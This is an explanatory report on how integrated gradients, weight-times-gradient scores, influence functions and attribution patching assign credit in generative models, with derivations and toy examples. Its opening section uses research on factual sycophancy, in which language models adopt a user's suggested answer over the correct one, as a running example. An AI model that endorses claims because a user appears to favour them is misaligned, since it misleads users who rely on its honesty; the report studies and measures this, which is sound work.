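# Integrated gradients, influence functions and weight-times-gradient scores: how each assigns credit in generative models

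## What can be given credit: inputs, weights and training examples

In machine learning, attribution means dividing the credit for a model's output among parts of the input, components inside the model or examples in its training data. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace these kinds of attribution to largely separate research communities. They argue that the methods share techniques and differ mainly in what they credit. One shared technique is the gradient, which measures how fast an output changes as a number it depends on changes. The three methods in this report all use gradients. Integrated gradients assign credit to inputs, weight-times-gradient scores to a model's weights, and influence functions to training examples. Researchers apply all three to generative models, which produce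 text or images.

Suppose a user asks a language model which group of musicians will include a cellist. The options include "symphony" and "band", and the user adds, "My tentative answer is option C ('band'), though I could be mistaken." A model that picks "symphony" when asked the question alone may now pick "band". *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) uses this prompt to study factual sycophancy, in which a model endorses a claim because the user appears to support it, and would otherwise reject it. This tendency varies considerably between models. In one of the paper's comparisons, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, so not every adoption was a mistake.

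Credit can be given to the words of a prompt, for example those that led a model to answer "band". Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, score the words of prompts in which a fictitious expert with a university affiliation endorses a wrong option. The model might be reacting to the expert's credentials or to the assertion that the answer is A. In the sycophantic cases, the assertion received more credit than the credentials.

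A method can also assign credit to a model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Shapira and colleagues examined two open models with billions of weights each. They scored the weights for their contribution to sycophantic answers and set 1,000 of them to zero in each model, about one in ten million of those eligible.

The weights were learned from training data, so credit can also go to the documents that made the model answer this way. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) ranked fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on traits such as sycophancy, then removed the highest-ranked examples and trained again.

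Inputs, weights and training examples offer separate explanations of the same answer, and their credits are not shares of a single total. Deleting the user's remark, zeroing some weights or retraining without certain documents might each restore "symphony". Each attribution score estimates the effect of one such change, and a score that estimates one effect well may not be a good estimate of another.

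### Functions, slopes and curvature

Mathematically, a network is a function F(w, x), where x is the input as a list of numbers and w is the list of weights. The value of F is the scalar target, the single number whose change someone wants to explain.

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the embedding as the model's entry point, where discrete tokens become continuous vectors. Gradient methods depend on that continuity, because they need inputs that can change by tiny amounts. A coordinate of the embedding for "band" can change by one thousandth, which is impossible for the word itself. A token's score is usually the sum of its coordinates' scores.

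Activations are the intermediate values that each layer computes between input and output. Payne, Patrick and Fernandez, in *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, point out that activations are transformations of the input, so methods for scoring inputs also apply to them. They argue that weights, which are a different class of object, need their own treatment.

The gradient of F is the list of its partial derivatives. Each entry, ∂F/∂zᵢ, is the slope of F along one coordinate zᵢ of the input or the weights, with all the others held fixed. Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes every entry in one backward pass through the network, which takes far less computation than changing millions of numbers one at a time.

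If F were a straight line, its slope at one point would settle its value everywhere. The first-order Taylor estimate (first-order estimate for short) treats F as if this were so. For a displacement δ, meaning a list of changes δᵢ to the coordinates, it predicts

F(z + δ) − F(z) ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂F/∂zᵢ

For F(z) = z² at z = 3, the slope is 6. A step of −0.1 gives an estimate of −0.6, close to the true change of −0.59. A step of −3, which takes z to zero, gives an estimate of −18, twice the true change of −9. Setting an input or a weight to zero can be a long step like this, and such steps cause much of the trouble with gradient scores.

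The Hessian supplies a correction for curvature. It is the matrix of second derivatives, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²F/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ. In the attribution of weights and training data, the function in question is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and the derivatives are with respect to the weights. Each entry is then the rate at which the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves. The second-order estimate adds the term

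½ Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢ Hᵢⱼ δⱼ

For z², the Hessian is 2. The extra term for the long step is ½ × 2 × 3² = 9, which brings the estimate from −18 to the correct −9.

In a network with many weights, the diagonal entries of the Hessian describe curvature along single weights and the off-diagonal entries describe interactions between pairs. First-order estimates leave out both and just add the weights' individual scores. Shapira and colleagues note that when many weights are removed at once, two weights with small individual scores may have a large joint effect, while two with large scores may be partly redundant. The full Hessian for eight billion weights has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical method that needs the matrix approximates it.

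### Choosing the number to explain

An image classifier produces one score per label, and that score is the natural scalar target. A generative model builds its output over many steps, so the analyst has to choose the target.

For a single token, the usual choice is the logit, the raw score a model computes for each token in its vocabulary before converting the scores into probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues end each prompt with "My answer is", take the likeliest of the letters A to D as the model's answer, and explain the logit of that letter. The token's probability or log-probability would also work, but the choice changes the result. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) ran integrated gradients on 120 factual questions and changed only the scalar target. The rankings of the prompt tokens under logit and log-probability had a rank correlation of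 0.57, where 1 would mean identical order. The correlation between log-probability and probability was even lower, at 0.47, although these two always rank candidate answers identically.

The reason is that the gradients differ. A logit belongs to one token, but the log-probability also depends on the competing tokens, so its gradient is the logit's gradient minus a probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. The gradient of the probability is the log-probability's gradient multiplied by the probability. This multiplication doesn't change the ranking of the scores at any single point, but integrated gradients average over many points with different multipliers, so the ranking can change.

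For a whole response y of several tokens, the standard target is the summed negative log-likelihood:

ℓ(x, y) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term is the negative log-probability of one token given the prompt and the response so far. A low total means the model assigns the response a high probability. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the same sum without the minus sign, over a chosen span of a stored response. The sign affects how to read a score, because support for an answer raises a log-probability and lowers a loss.

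This loss, −log p for a token of probability p, gives little weight to tokens the model predicts confidently, which affects every score built on its gradient. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The gradient of −log p equals the gradient of the negative log-odds times (1 − p), so a token predicted with 99% confidence keeps only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient, even if it states the fact under investigation. In one of the paper's tests, a training document known to contain the relevant fact ranked 582nd out of 1,000 under the ordinary loss and first under log-odds.

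Diffusion models, which generate most often images, have a different loss. Training takes a clean image x₀, mixes it with random noise ε at one of T levels, and adjusts the network until its output matches the noise. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, give the full derivation. In a simplified notation, the noisy image and the denoising loss are

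xₜ = aₜx₀ + √(1 − aₜ²) · ε

ℓ(w, x₀) = average over t and ε of ‖ε − ε_w(xₜ, t)‖²

where ε_w is the network's prediction of the noise and aₜ falls from near 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. In practice one estimates the average from a finite sample of levels and noise draws, so the scalar target itself carries some sampling error. It is also a stand-in. The quantity of real interest is the probability of generating a particular image, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues approach it through several proxies.

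### A gradient times a displacement

Once the scalar target is fixed, each basic score is a gradient multiplied by a displacement. The scores differ in where the displacement starts and ends.

| What receives credit | Displacement | First-order estimate of the change in F | Intervention that checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input feature xᵢ | From the input to a baseline x′ᵢ | (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ | Set the feature to its baseline and recompute F |
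| Weight wᵢ | From the weight to zero | −wᵢ · ∂F/∂wᵢ | Set the weight to zero and recompute F |
| Training example j | From the trained weights w to the weights w₋ⱼ obtained without the example | Σᵢ (w₋ⱼ − w)ᵢ · ∂F/∂wᵢ | Retrain without the example and recompute F |

A baseline is a reference value that stands for the absence of a feature, often zero. With a zero baseline, the estimated change in the target F from removing input xᵢ is −xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ. Most authors drop the minus sign, so that a feature whose removal would lower the target gets positive credit, and call the result gradient times input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, present it as the natural extension of how practitioners debug linear models, which is to look at each coefficient multiplied by its feature's value. Integrated gradients also multiply by the difference between the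 input and the baseline, but they use the average gradient along the path between the two instead of the gradient at the input.

The displacement is known exactly for an input or a weight, so the only approximation is the straight line. For a training example, the displacement must also be estimated, because finding w₋ⱼ exactly requires retraining. Influence functions estimate it from the example's gradient and the inverse of the Hessian, which adds a second source of error. This displacement covers all the weights at once, since leaving out one document can shift every one of them slightly.

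For a language model, the checks in the last column must keep the response fixed while the prompt changes. Nguyen insists that a test should change only the features eligible for credit and then re-score the original response, because generating a new response would test something else. The replacement must also match the baseline, since deleting the user's remark, setting its embeddings to zero and replacing its tokens with padding are different interventions that can give different results.

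Zeroing weights, or ablation, is simpler to do. Shapira and colleagues use the first-order estimates only to select weights, and measure every reported effect after setting those weights to zero. In image classifiers, Payne and colleagues zero weights both in order of score and at random, and count a ranking as informative if performance falls faster or slower than under random removal.

The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in the scalar target after retraining without that example. Measuring it for every example would take one training run each, so researchers usually remove a group. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) remove the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-scoring images from a training set of about 100,000, retrain from scratch, and measure how much the loss on the generated image rises. They call this the gold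 standard, but it was feasible only for their medium-sized model, not for Stable Diffusion, a large public image generator.

### Two models small enough to check by hand

Two toy models make all of these interventions easy. One is a network with a single weight and a single input:

F(w, x) = min(1, wx), with w = 2 and x = 1

The output rises with the product wx until the product reaches 1, then stays at 1. At the chosen values the product is 2, so the output is 1 and lies on the flat stretch. The shape comes from an example by Sundararajan and colleagues, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so f(x) equals min(1, x). Writing the weight separately lets us examine credit for both the input and the weight in the same model. Large networks have similar flat stretches, for example where a probability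 is already close to 1 and can barely rise.

The other toy model has one parameter, θ, and no input. It predicts the same number every time. Its training data are the observations 1, 2 and 6, and its loss on an observation y is ½(θ − y)². The slope of the total loss is

(θ − 1) + (θ − 2) + (θ − 6) = 3θ − 9

which is zero at θ = 3, the mean of the observations. Retraining without one observation means averaging the other two, so the leave-one-out effect, which costs a whole training run in a language model, here takes one line of arithmetic.

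## Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

The toy network F(w, x) = min(1, wx) has one input, x, and one weight, w. When w = 2 and x = 1, the output is capped at 1, so its slope with respect to x is 0. Gradient times input therefore gives x a score of 1 × 0 = 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

This problem is known as saturation, which *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes as a near-zero gradient despite a strong influence. Sundararajan and colleagues say the zero breaks a basic requirement they call sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. They propose integrated gradients to fix this.

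### Averaging the slope along a line

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The integrated gradient of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature travels.

In the toy network, with the weight fixed at 2 and a baseline of 0, the point on the line is simply x = α. Four equal steps, with the slope taken at the middle of each, give:

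| Midpoint α | Output min(1, 2α) | Slope with respect to x |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 3/8 | 3/4 | 2 |
| 5/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 7/8 | 1 | 0 |

The average slope is 1 and x changes by 1, so the score is 1, which equals the rise in the output from the baseline to the input.

The original recipe takes the slope at the end of each step instead of the middle. With four steps, one of those points is x = 1/2, where the output has a kink and no single slope. Software usually treats the slope of a ReLU at its kink as 0, which here gives a score of 1/2. For an even number of steps m, the score is 1 − 2/m, so 40 steps reduce the error to 5%. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough for that accuracy, although they used 100 to 1,000 on a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

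With a single step, the recipe evaluates the gradient only at the input. If the baseline is also zero, the formula becomes xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ, which is gradient times input. Cui and Fan (2026) derive this equivalence in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also notes it, and adds that researchers who study models' internal activations rediscovered the same product and named it attribution patching. Cui and Fan also consider a single step with the gradient taken at the baseline, which gives the first-order estimate from that point. For the toy network, this estimate is 2, compared with 0 when the gradient is taken at the input and a true change of 1.

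### Why the scores add up

Completeness means that the scores sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. To prove it, follow the output along the line with a function of one variable, g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)). It starts at g(0) = F(x′) and ends at g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, its slope is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 equals g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the integrated gradients, so

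Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

If the computed scores don't add up to the measured difference, Sundararajan and colleagues advise using more integration steps. This check catches errors in the integration, but it can't detect a badly chosen baseline.

Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that the original proof assumed too little for the fundamental theorem of calculus to apply. It assumed only that F is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so the integral of its slope is 0 rather than 1. Lerma and Lucas instead require F to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and to have a gradient at almost every point of the path. They consider the result suitable for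 common deep networks.

The second condition can fail even for a simple function. Take max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The whole path runs along the ridge x₁ = x₂, where the partial derivatives don't exist, so integrated gradients are undefined. Software still returns scores, but they depend on how the programmer writes the maximum. Software usually sets the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, while the equivalent ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives it all to x₁. Close to the ridge the scores exist but are unstable. Moving the input from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) shifts all the credit from x₁ to x₂. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove that scores for networks with ReLU or max functions can be hypersensitive to the input in this way. If the network's gradient is Lipschitz continuous,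 the scores are too.

### The axioms and the uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues were dissatisfied with existing tests of attributions, because a bad result could come from the altered data, the model or the attribution method. They instead argued from axioms, which are properties any good method should have.

| Axiom | Requirement | Why integrated gradients meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | A feature that alone differs from the baseline, and changes the output, gets a non-zero score | All other features travel zero distance, so this one gets the whole change |
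| Dummy | A feature on which the function never depends gets a score of zero | Its slope is zero everywhere |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores | The formula uses only the function's slopes |
| Linearity | The scores for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G | Slopes and integrals combine in the same way |
| Completeness | The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′) | The proof above |
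| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines get equal scores | Their slopes are equal all along the line |

Implementation invariance may look trivial, and Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, call it pointless for a method defined on functions alone. It matters for methods that pass credit backwards through the layers by rules of their own. Consider two small networks:

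ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every input. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assign 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that work layer by layer, assign the inputs different scores in each network.

The uniqueness argument starts with path methods, which can follow any route from the baseline to the input and credit each feature with the changes in output that occur as that feature moves. For F = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), Lerma and Lucas show that x₁'s credit is the area under the path and x₂'s is the area above it. The straight line gives each feature half the credit. A path that moves x₁ first and x₂ second gives all the credit to x₂, because the output stays at 0 until x₂ moves.

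Sundararajan and colleagues then claim that only path methods satisfy the dummy axiom, implementation invariance, linearity and completeness together, and that integrated gradients are the only path method that satisfies symmetry. They acknowledge that an average over several paths can satisfy all the axioms too. One such average is the Shapley-Shubik method, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every possible order. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit, while Shapley-Shubik gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

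Both claims needed repair. The first rests on a theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a joint project, where extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues object that the theorem does not carry over to networks, because a network's output can fall as well as rise. Their counterexample is a path that doubles back on itself. For F = x₁x₂, one such path starts at (0, 0), goes counterclockwise around the unit square, and then follows the bottom and right sides again to (1, 1). Each move up the right side gives x₂ a credit of 1, and the move back along the top gives x₁ a credit of −1. The total scores are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They sum correctly to 1, but x₁ has negative credit even though raising it never lowers the output.

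Lundstrom and colleagues rule out such paths by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. They prove that, for smooth functions, the methods satisfying this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that take a weighted average of the scores from paths that never double back. They extend the result to networks with ReLU and max functions, provided that almost all the paths do not run along kinks.

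The second claim fails for a different reason. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values and equal baselines. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others, so it satisfies the axiom without being integrated gradients. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) fix this by adding affine scale invariance, which requires that scores stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that use a single path without doubling back, only integrated gradients satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. The paper also gives sets of axioms that exclude methods that average over paths, such as Shapley-Shubik. The corrected uniqueness result therefore holds only if one accepts the extra axioms, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely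 that one attribution method is best for every purpose.

### How joint effects are divided

Features often produce an effect together, and completeness then requires a rule for dividing it. For a product of powers, integrated gradients divide the credit in proportion to the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both features at 2 and a zero baseline. The output is 2¹⁰¹, of which x₁ gets 100/101 and x₂ gets 1/101. The Shapley value gives each feature half.

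Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) find the same rule in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* by expanding a network's output as a Taylor series. At second order, each off-diagonal entry of the Hessian produces a joint effect of two features, and integrated gradients assign half of that effect to each. They consider this correct because the effect goes only to the features involved. Other divisions would also meet that condition, so the equal split is a convention.

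The convention limits what a score can predict about a single deletion. Compare two functions at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0):

| Function | Integrated gradients of x₁ and x₂ | Change when only x₁ is set to 0 | Change when both are set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1/2 and 1/2 | −1 | −1 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 | −1 |

Deleting x₁ has the largest possible effect on the product, which requires both features, and no effect on the capped sum, which requires only one, yet the scores are identical. Completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the effect of resetting all the features at once, so an individual score can differ from the effect of resetting that feature alone.

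### Choosing a baseline

Janzing and colleagues note that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying an alternative input. The baseline is that alternative. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* counts an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes clear which question the scores address.

A linear example shows how much the attributions can depend on the baseline. Suppose a courier charges 1 euro per kilometre and 2 euros per extra parcel, and a customer pays 9 euros for a trip of 5 kilometres with 2 extra parcels. The slopes are constant, so each input's integrated gradient is its slope times the difference between its value and its baseline value.

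| Baseline | Fee at baseline | Score for distance | Score for parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to deliver (0 km, 0 parcels) | €0 | 5 | 4 |
| Typical order (4 km, 0 parcels) | €4 | 1 | 4 |

Distance ranks first when the baseline is the empty order, but parcels rank first when it is the typical order. Both sets of scores are complete and exact, and neither the path nor any interaction affects them. The rankings differ because the scores explain why the delivery cost anything when the baseline is the empty order, and why it cost more than usual when the baseline is the typical order.

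For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a black pixel then always scores zero because it matches the baseline, even if the network recognises a blackbird by its black feathers. Deng and colleagues found a related bias in a photograph of a corgi, where integrated gradients with a black baseline favoured the white areas over the black ones. One remedy is to average the scores over several baselines, such as a black and a white image or a sample of training images. The averaged scores sum to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the baselines. This removes the dependence on one arbitrary picture, but someone still has to choose the set of baselines.

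Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero, so that the attributions explain the whole output, and that contains no signal. A score near zero is not enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions might reflect the alterations. For text they recommend a zero embedding, although no word has one. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an embedding of zero represents a complete lack of importance.

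Cui and Fan reject the first guideline, that the baseline should produce an output near zero. They study networks that locate objects in images, where the output to explain may be the coordinate of a box. A black image still produces boxes with coordinates well away from zero, and finding an input that produces exactly zero is almost impossible. They would choose the baseline by looking only at the input, and read the scores as explaining the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline. This seems the safer reading in general. A near-zero baseline output makes the scores easier to describe, but completeness holds without it.

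Integrated gradients also depends on the points between the baseline and the input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that an average state of a physical system may never occur, which may be a problem if a network has learned only from states that do. In a language model, the halfway point on a path from an all-zero baseline is a sequence of half-strength embeddings, which correspond to no text. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that such paths perform poorly for this reason. Near the baseline, the scores are dominated by attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The paper's version of the method takes the length of each token's vector of scores instead of adding up its entries. This drops the signs and loses completeness, so the results may not apply fully to the standard form.

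Some models have a better baseline for representing an absent token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a model trained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask embedding came to represent missing information. Models that generate one token at a time have no trained equivalent. However, masking replaces a token outright, so training included both ends of the path, the mask embedding and the token embedding, but probably not the blends between them.

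Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no method of this kind is free of assumptions. They ask researchers to report the reference and the path along with the scores. For a generative model, researchers should also report the scalar target.

### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

Even with a suitable baseline, we cannot in general safely conclude from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a zero score that the feature doesn't matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this.

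Three functions of one input are enough to see the problem:

- F(x) = min(1, 2x), the toy network
- G(x) = x
- H(x) = 1.5x up to x = 0.8, and 2 − x after that

All three functions equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With those two points as baseline and input, any complete method must give x a score of 1 in each function, because x is the only feature. But a slight increase in x from 1 raises G, lowers H and leaves F unchanged. The ordinary gradients at x = 1 distinguish the three functions, since they are 1 for G, −1 for H and 0 for F. In the toy network, gradient times input gave x a score of 0, which was wrong as a measure of the effect of removing x but correctly indicated that a small change in x would have no effect.

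The theorem extends this to many features. Suppose a user must decide between two descriptions of how the output behaves as one feature varies within a set distance of its current value, for example "rising" and "falling". The user sees only the attribution scores. Specificity is the chance of recognising the first description when it is true, and sensitivity (unrelated to the axiom of that name) is the same for the second. Both refer to the worst case over all the models that fit the description. Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every complete and linear method, and every rule for interpreting its scores,

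specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

"Linear" here is a narrower requirement than the axiom in the table. It requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, both satisfy this requirement.

The result has two main conditions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood, as a black image or a zero vector normally does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are made of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition for any piecewise linear behaviour. Under these conditions, for any score and any local behaviour, some model in the class has both, so the score alone can't show whether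 a model behaves that way. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models because their slope is the same everywhere.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two responses to the possible objection that a worst case over all possible networks is weak evidence about trained ones. First, they consider the simple functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, any complete and linear score disagrees in sign with the slope at least a quarter of the time.

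The second is an experiment on five tabular datasets, including credit applications and wine chemistry, and three sets of small images. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks and scored 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded whether the output rose or fell and how much it varied. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted these results about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Integrated gradients generally did worse with an all-zero baseline than with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum. On the tabular data, plain gradients and other local methods were sometimes much better than chance, but on images every method was close to chance.

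These experiments are strong evidence against using integrated gradients to predict small changes. But none of them moves the input all the way to the baseline, so they don't test the change the method was designed for. They also used small classifiers and predictors, not generative models.

Narrower questions do have reliable answers. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can always distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one if the change in question is small enough. For larger changes, they recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input, and the user wants to know whether moving a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. A test with n random trials never raises a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive feature with probability

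1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials detect a single sensitive feature about 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten such features need roughly 20,000 trials for a detection rate above 90%. Searching a whole range of values requires these repeated trials, but measuring the effect of resetting one feature to a chosen baseline takes only one extra run of the model.

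## Path and single-gradient scores inside language models

When a language model generates text, attribution methods usually score the input tokens separately for each output token, as described in *Week 7*, a Bau Lab course page on attribution. The inputs are the embeddings of the prompt and of the tokens generated so far.

Scoring the prompt separately for each generated token takes one backward pass per token with gradient times input and 50 with 50-step integrated gradients, so integrated gradients takes 10,000 passes for a 200-token response. Using the total log-probability of the response as the scalar target cuts this to 50. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, a prompt token's score for the whole response is the sum of its scores for the individual output tokens. A prompt token that makes half the response more likely and the other half less likely can therefore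 score close to zero.

The target can also be part of a response. Pala, Toh and Poria (2026), in *GRAIL*, scored the reasoning in a mathematical solution by its effect on the loss over the final-answer tokens. They computed gradient times input for each token's embedding and took the length of the resulting vector, which requires one forward and one backward pass. They then trained models with more weight on the high-scoring tokens. Across five models, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 3.6 percentage points higher than with training that weights all tokens equally. The scores were evidently useful for training, but this result doesn't show that removing a high-scoring token would change the answer. The scores also can't show whether a token supported the answer or worked against it, because a length has no sign.

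### Paths closer to real words

Integrated gradients follows a straight path that passes through embeddings that correspond to no word. Uniform discretized integrated gradients, a 2024 method, uses a path that stays closer to the embeddings of actual words. Bau Lab reports that it outperforms standard integrated gradients on sentiment analysis and question answering.

The new path can change only how joint effects are split among the tokens, because the total depends only on the endpoints. So even with a path made entirely of real words, a token's score would not measure the effect of deleting that token alone. Bau Lab recommends checking high scores by removing the tokens, although this can make the text unnatural.

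### Patching an activation and estimating the result

For an activation inside the network, a natural alternative to a zero baseline is the activation's value on a different prompt. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and most of the tests below use it. The baseline could come from a counterfactual prompt that replaces the second "John" with "Bob", so that neither Mary nor John is the obvious recipient.

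Activation patching runs the model on both prompts, copies one component's activation from the counterfactual run into the clean run, and recomputes everything that depends on it. The component may be an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or a neuron. The measured effect is the change in a scalar target, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This is an ablation with the counterfactual activation as its baseline. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, note one argument for this baseline, which is that the component only takes values it would actually take on some input.

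Let a be the clean activation, a′ the counterfactual one, and M(a) the scalar target as a function of this activation alone. The exact effect of the patch is M(a′) − M(a). Attribution patching uses the first-order estimate

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

which is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the two activations. If a′ is zero, this is gradient times input with a minus sign.

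As *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes, the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes supply both sets of activations, and the backward pass supplies the gradient for every component at once. Exact patching needs an extra forward pass for each component, so covering every attention head in Llama-3.1-8B takes 1,024 extra passes per prompt.

### Saturation and cancellation

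An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With two tokens, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between their scores. If that weight is 1% on the clean prompt and 50% on the counterfactual, s must rise by ln 99, about 4.6, but the slope of the weight with respect to s at the clean prompt is only 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

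| Where the gradient is taken | Estimated change in the weight |
|---|---|
| Once, at the clean score | 0.05 |
| Once, halfway to the counterfactual score | 0.38 |
| Five times, in the middle of each of five steps | 0.49 |
| Five times, at the end of each of five steps | 0.60 |
| True change | 0.49 |

The single gradient at the clean prompt misses nine tenths of the effect. The same error occurs in the other direction when a weight falls from 99% to 50%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small weight α becomes large only after its score has changed by about log(1/α).

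A single gradient taken at the midpoint recovers much of the loss here and is exact for a quadratic function. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that midpoint gradients gave estimates close to the measured effects at the model's readout. For longer paths, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes a gradient at the middle of each step, because the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps. With gradients at the end of each step, the error shrinks only in proportion to the number of steps.

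The other known problem is cancellation, which can occur when a component raises the target directly but also activates a later component that lowers it. In M(a) = a − min(1, a), the second term is the opposing component, which can't exceed 1. At a = 0.5, the two terms' slopes are 1 and −1, so the gradient is 0 and attribution patching predicts no effect. But if the patch raises a to 3, the opposing term stops at 1 and M rises from 0 to 2. Averaging the gradient along the path from 0.5 to 3 gives 0.8, and multiplying by the change in a gives the correct effect, 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.

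Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of attribution patching's error to the network downstream of the patched component. The largest term that the first-order estimate omits is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a is the change in activation and H is the Hessian of the target with respect to the activation. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the activation function gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

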